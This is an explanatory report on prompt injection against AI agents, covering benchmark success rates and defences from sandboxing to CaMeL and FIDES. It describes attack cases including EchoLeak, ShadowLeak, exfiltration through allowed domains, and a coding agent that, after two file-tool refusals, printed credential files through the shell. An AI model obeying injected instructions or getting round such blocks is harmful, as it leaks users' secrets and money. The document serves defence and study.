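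Developers often report a detector's area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well it ranks attacks above clean text. In use, a detector also needs a threshold, and if the threshold is poor, a detector with a high AUC can still flag clean text or miss attacks. PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on one benchmark but flagged 89% of the clean text as an attack. Attention Tracker ranked every attack above the clean text on the exam questions but still missed 69% of the attacks. It missed all of them after Jia and colleagues adapted the attack.

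Adding more attacks to a model's training doesn't necessarily help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on attacks collected by two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. At worst, new attacks succeeded against the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups tested. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the extra examples taught the model little.

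They then built PIPETTE, which rewards the attacking tool for finding new kinds of attack and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the trained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more tasks without attacks than the original did. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 tasks.

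### Rates for the models of 2026

The newest large models resist injection far better than the ones in most of these experiments. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from a competition, chosen because they worked on several models, so it does not test attackers who adapt to the model they face.

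OpenAI's more recent figures for GPT-6 Sol are 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If the second figure is the share of attacks that failed, about one in 35 succeeded. Google's system card for Gemini 3 gives no absolute rates, according to VentureBeat. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. These figures come from different tests, so a buyer cannot use them to rank the companies.

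Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against adaptive attackers, who made 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use and ten in web browsing. The table shows the results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts. The safeguards in the last column include probes that scan tool results for injected instructions. For browsing, they also include a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. Anthropic calls this combination auto mode.

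| Setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Attacks on the previous model, Opus 4.8, succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts and 31.5% of browsing attempts. But resistance does not rise steadily with each model or carry over from one setting to another. Claude Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding and far worse in browsing, where 29.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate in browsing, at 0.93%.

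### What retries do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The rates reported for Claude Opus 4.5 rose more slowly than this, from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, because some targets were much harder to break than others. Narisetty et al. and VentureBeat attribute these rates to coding agents, but according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, they come from a Gray Swan benchmark, which covers tool use in general. For coding, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 gives 0.3% with one attempt and 10.0% with 200.

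A simple split between easy and hard targets would account for the benchmark's figures. If attacks never worked on 37% of the targets and each attempt had a 7.5% chance of working on the rest, the overall rates would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as reported. Other patterns could fit the same figures, and a thousand attempts or a new kind of attack might still succeed against the resistant 37%.

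The coding results for Opus 5 are just as uneven. If the 0.56% rate had applied equally to every scenario, 200 attempts at each would have broken about 27 of the 40, but only 13 were broken. The other 27 are therefore safer than the average rate suggests, but the 13 are more exposed, since an attacker can look for weak targets and ignore the rest.

An attacker can also spread his attempts over many victims. If he sends one email to each of 10,000 people whose assistants fail 0.2% of the time, he can expect about 20 successes. Anthropic notes that a single injection on a public web page can reach every agent that reads it, without the attacker choosing a target.

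### The case for relying on the model

Some observers think these improvements change the problem. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), calls Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The zero in the browsing test led to The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) still considers prevention impossible in the general case, but says models are getting much better at blocking specific attacks.

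Anthropic's adaptive tests may also exaggerate the danger. The attackers in those tests could practise on the actual test scenarios and try each one many times. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up the agent, and they risk being noticed with every failed attempt. The surveys of public web pages also found that most injections in circulation are crude.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that real attacks on ChatGPT usually try to make it send private information to a third party. Most of the attacks OpenAI knows about fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. OpenAI also expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. Companies already give employees access to money and private files, even though some employees fall for scams.

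For many uses, a low rate of successful injections is good enough. If Alice's assistant could only summarise newsletters, one attack in several hundred might succeed and give her a misleading summary. She would lose more by giving up the assistant. Training also interferes less with the assistant's work than some filters do. Under one attack in the PIPETTE experiments, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but it discarded so much data that the agent completed only 16% of the user's tasks.

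### An average is not a bound

The case for relying on the model is strong where failures do little harm or attackers have little reason to persist, but it's weaker for Alice's bank account. Let A be the set of texts the stranger could write, and p(a) the probability that a text a causes harm. A benchmark estimates the average of p(a) over its test texts, but a guarantee has to limit the largest value of p(a) anywhere in A, because the stranger chooses the text.

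The success rate of randomly chosen attack texts can be far lower than that of an attacker who searches for one that works. If one text in a million always worked and the rest never did, the measured success rate for random texts would be 0.0001%. An attacker who found the right text would succeed every time, and could reuse or sell it. A parameterised query has no such text, because no value put in a placeholder can alter the command.

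Testing cannot close this gap. A successful attack shows that the largest value of p(a) is at least the observed rate, but when a search for attacks fails, a better search might still succeed. Nasr and colleagues therefore say that an experiment can at most fail to show that a defence is broken. Even if 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, and attackers do not sample at random.

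Auto mode makes attacks harder, since an attacker has to get past the probes and the classifier as well as the model. Anthropic designed the two safeguards to fail independently, but both depend on whether something looks dangerous, so a text that resembles ordinary business might get past both. OpenAI says that filters rarely catch fully developed attacks of this kind, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It describes a 2025 attack, disguised as routine office correspondence, that worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. OpenAI's count of failed attacks is also incomplete, because it leaves out any successful attack that nobody noticed.

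OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). The company hopes to reduce the risk by training an AI attacker to find new injections before criminals do, and by responding quickly to them. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that such work can catch obvious failures but leaves the underlying problem in place until agents have clearer limits on what they may do.

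In its advice to developers, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to deceive him, so its software limits how much he can refund.

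## Which limits hold whatever the model does?

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker and suggests that developers ask what controls a person in the agent's job would be subject to, then build the same controls around the agent. Alice can set most of them before her assistant reads its first email. A hijacked model can still do some things under each control, so she has to know what each one checks and where.

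OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), distinguishes what an agent can reach from its "effective blast radius", the harm still possible once the controls are working. It also calls for identifying the most serious action the agent can complete before an independent person or system has to make another decision. If the assistant can only draft emails and Alice has to send them, the worst it can do with email is write a bad draft.

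### Tools, permissions and credentials

The simplest limit is to leave a tool out. The harness refuses calls to any tool not on its list, though a hijacked model can still use the listed tools, alone or in combination. OpenAI warns that a shell, a tool that runs typed commands, can bypass other controls if it has open access to the network. The list of tools can also change after Alice has approved it. An update may add write access to a connection that could only read data from an outside service, so OpenAI advises companies to keep new actions unavailable until someone has reviewed them.

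The file service can also check each request against Alice's own rights, but that still lets the assistant read everything she can. AWS's *Design principles* call for more than this: a separate identity for each agent, with the minimum privileges for its job and new credentials for each session. The assistant's rights should be the overlap of three sets:

R = R_user ∩ R_agent ∩ R_task

R_user is what Alice may do, R_agent is what the company lets any such assistant do, and R_task is what the current job needs. Without R_user, the assistant could repeat the accident at Tymshare, where the compiler wrote to a file that its user had no right to change. Without R_task, it can open the confidential contract even when the job only needs invoices.

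Credentials implement R_task. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, giving the agent a task creates a token that records who asked and why. The harness exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each intended for one resource and one action, and the service checks the credential on every request. If the model tries to open the contract using a credential for the invoices folder, the file service rejects the request.

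The model should not be able to read the credential either. If a key appears in the context or in a file the agent can open, the model can send it to an attacker, who can then use it from his own computer, outside the harness. With secret injection, software outside the agent adds the key after the model has written its request. This prevents a hijacked model from leaking the key, though it can still misuse the service during the session.

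A short lifetime limits the damage if a key leaks anyway. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent may not cancel the tokens it has already received, and that cancelling a token does not stop work already under way. Alice therefore needs to be able to stop the agent and cancel its tokens.

### Arguments and amounts

A default-deny check on arguments, such as Alice's list of permitted email recipients, works for a field with a known set of acceptable values. But almost any text could be a legitimate email body, so a hijacked model can still send any text to the permitted recipients.

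OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A spending cap in the harness covers only the payments that pass through the harness. The same cap at the bank also covers payments made by a program the agent wrote or by someone who stole the agent's key.

The cap has to apply to total spending. If the bank limited each payment to £500 but not the number of payments, a hijacked model could make twenty and spend £10,000. With a limit of £500 a day, Alice can lose at most £500 for each day before she notices.

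A payment can stay within every such limit and still be unauthorised. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be acceptable, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. A bank can check the payee and the amount but cannot know what Alice asked for.

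### Why NVIDIA wants limits in the operating system

Coding agents are harder to confine because they write and run programs. A harness can inspect a command before it starts, but the command may launch other programs, and the harness cannot see or control what those do. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, therefore recommends that the operating system enforce the limits. A program has to go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, so a sandbox at that level can restrict the program and everything it launches, directly or indirectly. Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, is one such sandbox.

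Google's coding tool Antigravity shows what can happen without such a sandbox. By default, it refused to open files that a project had excluded from its shared code. These files often contain passwords. The security firm PromptArmor planted instructions on a web page telling the agent to collect credentials. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes how the model tried to open one of these files with two file-reading tools, was refused both times, and then turned to the command line to print it. An operating-system rule against reading that file would have stopped all three attempts.

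NVIDIA's red team, whose members attack systems to find their weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory:

- The sandbox blocks network connections except to known-good destinations. Otherwise an attacker could extract data or take control of the machine remotely.
- It blocks writing outside the workspace, the folder the agent is working in. Some files elsewhere run automatically, for example when the user opens a command line, so an attacker who alters one can get his code to run later without restrictions.
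- It blocks changes to the agent's own configuration files, even those inside the workspace. These files can define commands that run at set moments, often outside the sandbox.

The guidance also specifies when a user may make exceptions. The agent can read and write freely in its workspace, apart from configuration files, and can perform a few listed operations elsewhere. Anything else needs the user's approval each time. Company rules protecting critical files override that approval, and no approval lets the agent change its own configuration files, which the user has to edit herself.

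Inside such a sandbox, a hijacked agent can still damage or misuse anything in its workspace and send data to any permitted destination. A flaw in the operating system might also let the agent escape. Ordinary containers, a common form of sandbox, share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. NVIDIA recommends virtualization, which gives the sandbox a separate kernel.

The UT Austin lecture *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* compares four protections against an attack in which code from an outside contributor contains a comment with instructions for the agent to upload the developer's private login key. A checkpoint is useless here because restoring earlier versions of files cannot take back a key that someone has already received. A permission prompt works only if the developer reads it. A file sandbox stops the agent from reading the key, and a network sandbox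 stops the upload, so either would be enough.

Sandboxes also matter when another model supervises the agent. Willison (2026) describes a case in which Claude's auto mode allowed a malware process to start. Claude detected the compromise, but auto mode then blocked its command to stop the process. Johann Rehberger, the researcher who reported the case, advises running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials within reach.

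### Following data from source to sink

Alice can work out where she needs limits by using source-and-sink analysis, an older security method that OpenAI applies to ChatGPT. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both. Alice's inbox and any web page the assistant reads are sources. The assistant's sinks include its email and payment tools. Its job includes reading strangers' mail, so Alice cannot close the inbox and has to restrict the sinks.

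Web requests are easy to overlook as a sink because fetching a page looks like reading. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) gave an agent secret data and asked it to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions to send the data out. The attack succeeded in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on the agent's written answer missed 95% of the successful attacks because the summaries looked normal.

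A blocked connection carries no data, whichever model requests it. Network controls, such as a list of allowed domains, worked considerably better than defences in the prompt, which gave limited protection. A filter that examined requests one at a time could miss a secret that the agent sent in pieces. Lan and colleagues used only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and put the secret directly in its context, so the 89% figure is a poor guide to other agents.

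OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an agent allowed to open only well-known sites can still end up at an attacker's domain, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list of allowed sites would also block much of the web and produce so many warnings that users might stop reading them.

OpenAI's alternative, Safe Url, checks the complete address. Before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, Safe Url looks for an exact match in an index of public web addresses, which a crawler builds without access to users' conversations. If the model had invented an address containing Alice's account number, there would normally be no match. Safe Url would then tell the agent to try another site, or warn Alice and let her decide whether to load the address.

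A hijacked model can still choose which indexed addresses to load, and its choices can leak information to the owner of those pages. If an attacker has n indexed pages, one visit reveals at most log₂ n bits and k visits reveal at most k log₂ n, not counting what he can learn from their timing. With 36 pages and 20 visits, that is about 103 bits, enough for a bank account number but far too little for a contract. Rehberger described this kind of leak in 2023 and discusses it in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He suggests that agents should not load the same address twice in a session, which would make the leak harder to exploit but would not remove it. He also warns that developers may forget to apply the check everywhere. An earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's iPhone and Mac apps.

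Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude, which could open only exact addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, except that it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. According to Willison, Ayush Paul exploited this exception to obtain a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic removed the exception.

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, blocks this route more firmly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing in this mode uses stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also disables Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, which is a serious loss for many users. It does not restrict network access in Codex, and connected apps may still leak data.

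For those apps, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page advises administrators not to enable an action that writes data unless they can confirm that an attacker will not see the result. By this standard, adding an entry to a calendar that only Alice's colleagues can read is safer than posting a comment on a public page.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Alice's assistant has all three. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, and companies that find this combination in their products usually block the outside communication. Willison warns that users who combine tools from different makers have no vendor to block it for them.

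Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

The third property is broader than Willison's, because it includes actions such as deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants the agent's actions to be approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

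Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like Alice's. Without [A], it would read mail only from trusted senders, so Alice would miss enquiries from new customers. Without [B], it would have no private data, so it could not manage her real inbox. Without [C], it could write only to trusted recipients unless a person approved the message, which is the most practical choice for her. An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Any injected instructions would still be in its context, but it could not send the files out.

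Two properties can be enough to cause harm. In an update to *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected to Meta treating the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. Such an agent could fill a public website with spam even without private data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, told a conference that research had already shown attacks working with only two properties. He considers both frameworks helpful heuristics but not a complete defence.

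Meta says the rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's reply. An assistant with [A] and [B] but not [C] could falsely tell Alice that a supplier had changed its bank account, and she might then pay the stranger herself.

The trifecta is a better guide to data theft than to other harms. To steal data through an injection, an attacker needs a way to influence the model, data worth stealing and a way to get it out, so completely removing any of these prevents the theft. Sabotage doesn't require private data, but source-and-sink analysis still covers it because a sink can be any dangerous action, including one that discloses nothing.

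### Alice's assistant before and after

The table shows how Alice might apply these limits. The last row covers the assistant's reply, which can cause harm even though it is not a tool.

| Tool or output | Worst outcome before | Limit | Worst outcome that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | The model collects years of private mail for another tool to send | The mail service issues a read-only credential for the last 30 days | The model still reads the stranger's text and a month of private mail |
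| Read files | The model reads the confidential contract | The file service issues a credential for the invoices folder only | The model reads every invoice |
| Fetch web pages | A web request takes the contract to the stranger's site | The harness loads only exact addresses from an independent public index | The choice of pages reveals a few facts |
| Send email | The stranger receives the contract, and customers receive fraudulent messages | The harness refuses recipients outside the company | A colleague receives a false message from Alice's address |
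| Pay invoices | The stranger empties the account | The bank accepts only payees Alice has saved, up to £500 a day in total | The wrong supplier receives up to £500 a day until Alice notices |
| Reply to Alice | An image in the reply sends data to the stranger's site as it loads | Her screen shows plain text and loads nothing | Alice acts on a false summary |

The stranger can no longer get the contract from the files or receive a payment directly. But if someone emailed Alice the contract last week, the model could still find it in her inbox. A hijacked assistant could also write to a colleague in Alice's name and ask him to forward the contract to the stranger. The harness would allow this message because the colleague is on the list.

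The limits also restrict legitimate work. Alice has to add new suppliers and answer new customers herself, and the assistant cannot pay a £900 invoice. She could raise the cap and allow more recipients, but a hijacked model could use those permissions too.

### How these limits fail

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files, could not send email. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from outside could still make it disclose internal data, without the user clicking anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past several defences. A classifier failed to recognise the injection, and a filter on Copilot's answers missed an image address that contained private data. The user's software automatically loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those domains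 belonged to a Microsoft service that could fetch other addresses, so it passed the data on to the attacker.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, and the public advisory, CVE-2025-32711, followed in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

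A list of allowed destinations protects Alice only if she knows who can read what arrives at each one. Willison records several other cases where data could leave through an allowed destination. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only listed domains, but the list included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could have an account and receive uploaded files. Antigravity's default list included a public site where anyone can set up a page and see the requests sent to it. Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and showed that customer data would reach them. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, but images in those emails could send data out when the user opened the email.

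Approved commands can do more than the user intended. Fogel said that allow-lists had made some attacks easier because the commands the agent needed were already on them. Installing a software package is especially risky because it runs other people's code with the user's privileges.

This problem also limits what tests of the model can show. Anthropic commissioned an evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and gave the example of a project whose instructions tell the agent to run a package before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the package steals data. A sandbox might not stop the package from running, but it could block access to credentials and unapproved network destinations.

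An agent that can edit its settings may be able to remove its own limits. Fogel described cases in which an agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. NVIDIA notes that some coding tools keep their lists of allowed and forbidden commands in the workspace, where the agent can normally write. An attacker who adds a harmful configuration file to a shared project can affect everyone who copies the project.

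People also assume, without checking, that an agent is isolated. OpenAI warns that a harness does not by itself provide a sandbox. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that models had reached real outside systems from misconfigured test environments. OpenAI recommends testing each boundary with normal use and with plausible attempts to bypass it, then checking what happened.

Alice could try to pay one penny to an account she has not saved, or request a harmless file outside the invoices folder. She should send these requests herself, using the assistant's credentials, because if she asked the model and it refused, she would not learn whether the bank and the file service would have refused too.

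## How can an agent use untrusted text without letting it choose the actions?

The bank's limit stops Alice's assistant from paying any account she has not saved, even when she typed the number herself, because the bank cannot tell where the number came from. A harness that records who wrote each piece of text can apply stricter limits to the stranger's text than to Alice's.

### Lowering privileges after reading

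David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The stranger may send Alice a message but may not open her files or pay from her account, so once her assistant has read his email, it may not do those things either.

Kenneth Biba set out a similar idea in 1977 in a model of integrity, which here means protection against improper changes. Narisetty and colleagues apply two of its rules to agents. A component that reads data of lower integrity than its own drops to the level of that data, and no component may change anything above its current level. Let I(m) be the integrity of the model, I(t) that of a text, and I(a) the level that an action requires:

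- When m reads t, I(m) becomes min(I(m), I(t)).
- m may perform a only if I(m) ≥ I(a).

An agent needs both rules. Without the first, the assistant would keep Alice's integrity level after reading the stranger's email, so the harness would allow the payment. Without the second, the harness would record that the email had lowered the assistant's integrity but allow the payment anyway. The level can rise again only through endorsement, which is approval given through a trusted channel. Alice endorses a payment when she checks the account number and approves it.

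Biba's rules cover integrity but not secrecy, so they need a separate rule about who may receive private data. They also make an ordinary agent useless for Alice's purpose, because once her assistant opens the inbox, it drops to the stranger's integrity level and can no longer pay the invoices it finds there. Designers therefore try to keep strangers' text away from the component that chooses the actions, so that this component can keep its privileges.

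### Fixing the plan before reading

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants today's schedule sent to his boss. The model plans one call to read the calendar and another to email the boss. Hostile text in a calendar entry cannot add a third call, but it can change anything in the body of the email, because the model writes the body after reading the calendar.

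Security engineers call this protection control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it for agents: the agent is confined to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

This would protect Alice's contract, because the agent does not need to open it to summarise mail and pay invoices. Her money would still be at risk. The plan includes a payment, but the agent has to get the account number from the mail after the plan is made, so the stranger can supply his own.

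### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes requests from the user and chooses tool calls, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools and moves values between the models.

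Suppose Alice asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, so the controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the output as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to show VAR2 to Alice. An instruction hidden in the email may take over the quarantined model and corrupt the summary, but that model cannot call tools, and the privileged model never receives the summary.

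Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. The answer may still be wrong, but a category name such as "invoice" cannot carry a new instruction.

The pattern protects the choice of tools better than it protects the values passed to them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, illustrates this with a user who wants to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document, but the quarantined model has to read the notes. Anyone who can write in the notes can make it return a different address.

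### How CaMeL handles Alice's invoices

The same researchers built CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close this gap. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values derive from which others.

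Alice's request was to summarise her new mail and pay whatever is due. The program might look like this, with `reader` standing for the quarantined model:

```
mail = read_new_mail()
summary = reader("Summarise these messages", mail)
bills = reader("List the account and amount on each invoice", mail)
for bill in bills:
    pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
show(summary)
```

The privileged model writes all of this before the interpreter opens the inbox, so the stranger cannot add a line. No line opens a file or sends an email, so he cannot get the contract.

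In *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), each value carries tags that record its sources and permitted readers. When the interpreter runs the first line, it tags the messages with their senders. In the third line, the quarantined model reads the stranger's hidden text and, in the worst case, returns his account number as the one to pay. The interpreter copies the message's tags to the number, so `bill.account` now has the stranger as a source. It does not judge whether the number is genuine.

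Before `pay` runs, the interpreter calls that tool's policy, a short Python function that receives the arguments with their tags and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, along with a reason. Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule for payments, which forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount derives from an untrusted source. Both do here, so the interpreter blocks the payment, even though the quarantined model fully obeyed the stranger.

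The rule would also block every genuine invoice that arrives by email. Alice could loosen it, as Willison describes for email recipients, by letting the agent pay accounts on a list she trusts and requiring it to ask her about any others. The agent would then pay her regular suppliers but ask her before sending money to the stranger's account.

The tags also let Alice pay an account she has never saved, which the bank's list of saved payees prevented. If she types "pay £300 to account 12345678", she is the number's only source, so the policy can allow the payment. If the same number came from the stranger's email, the policy could refuse the payment.

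The readers tag protects secrets in a similar way. If only Alice and her lawyer may read the contract, the policy can block the email tool from sending the contract's text to anyone else, including colleagues the assistant normally writes to. Willison also mentions that because extracting facts from text is easier than planning, a small quarantined model could run on Alice's own computer. The company that provides the privileged model would then receive her requests but not her mail.

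CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, can find some violations before the program runs. It translates the program into a finite set of states and searches every path through them. In Alice's program the recipient of each payment always comes from the quarantined model, so under the strict rule CaMeLoT could reject the program without opening the inbox. It would then describe the offending path to the privileged model, which could try to write a better program. The check against Alice's trusted accounts has to wait until the program runs, because it depends on the actual account number. CaMeLoT also treats a loop as if it might repeat any number of times, which keeps the search finite but can lead it to reject safe programs.

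### Labels in FIDES

Information-flow control labels data by origin and secrecy, carries the labels along as software uses the data, and checks them before an action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built an agent called FIDES this way at Microsoft, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the dual-LLM pattern, but they plan differently. CaMeL's privileged model writes a whole program in advance, while the planning model in FIDES runs in the usual agent loop, choosing each tool call after the previous one finishes.

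FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and can attach a set of permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who may read both may read the result. Suppose Alice and Ben may read a contract, while Alice and Carol may read an invoice. For a report that draws on the two documents, the permitted readers are:

{Alice, Ben} ∩ {Alice, Carol} = {Alice}

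Nobody can say precisely which parts of a model's input shaped its output. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of everything in the model's context, even if most of it had no influence.

Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first permits a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted. The second permits a call that sends data only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. On its own, the second policy would let an injection trigger a message, but not one that discloses private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Developers can also write finer rules. For an email, they might require a trusted recipient but accept a body that quotes an untrusted web page.

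One untrusted email would normally make the planner's whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids this by putting a tool result in a variable whenever showing it to the planner would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can read other results directly, such as entries from a calendar that only Alice can edit, whereas CaMeL's privileged model never reads tool results directly.

Sometimes the planner needs to know what a hidden variable contains. It can open the variable and accept the more restrictive label, or it can ask a quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed format. FIDES includes that format in the label. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, a limit that free text doesn't have, so a policy may let such an answer about untrusted text influence a consequential action.

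This limits the attacker's information, but a single bit can do great harm. If Alice wants the assistant to release a £10,000 deposit once a supplier confirms delivery, one false "yes" costs her the money. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) adds that a reviewer looking at one run cannot tell whether an answer that got through was a harmless exception or a real leak. It also notes that FIDES's evaluation did not use the exception.

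Hiding text from the planner works best for tasks that Costa and colleagues call data-independent, where the same sequence of tool calls works regardless of what the data contains. Forwarding Alice's three latest emails to a colleague is an example. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent, because the planner cannot choose the tools until it has read the list. If strangers can add items to that list, either the planner has to read their text and lose its privileges, or Alice has to choose the tools.

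### Six design patterns

Many developers need an agent for one narrow job and can use something simpler than CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable security guarantees, so every pattern gives up some flexibility.

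| Pattern | What it permits | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer a link to the latest order | The model receives no results, so it cannot discuss them or choose a next step |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls, then runs them on untrusted data | The list cannot adapt, and untrusted text can alter the contents of a call |
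| Map-reduce | A separate model examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Free-text findings cannot safely reach a model with tools, and a document can cause its own misclassification |
| Dual LLM | A planner handles untrusted values by name while a model without tools reads them | The planner cannot respond to what the text says, and the values may be false |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | The program is fixed in advance, and untrusted text can alter the values in it |
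| Context-minimization | The system acts on a user's request, then deletes its wording before the model replies | The model cannot refer back to the wording, which may already have affected the action |

Context-minimization guards against hostile users. Someone might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and include text meant to get a large discount. If the system turns the request into a database query and removes the customer's words before the model writes its answer, those words cannot influence the quote.

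CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute suitable for an email and calendar assistant like Alice's, but they list only dual LLM for a software engineering agent.

### False values and chosen branches

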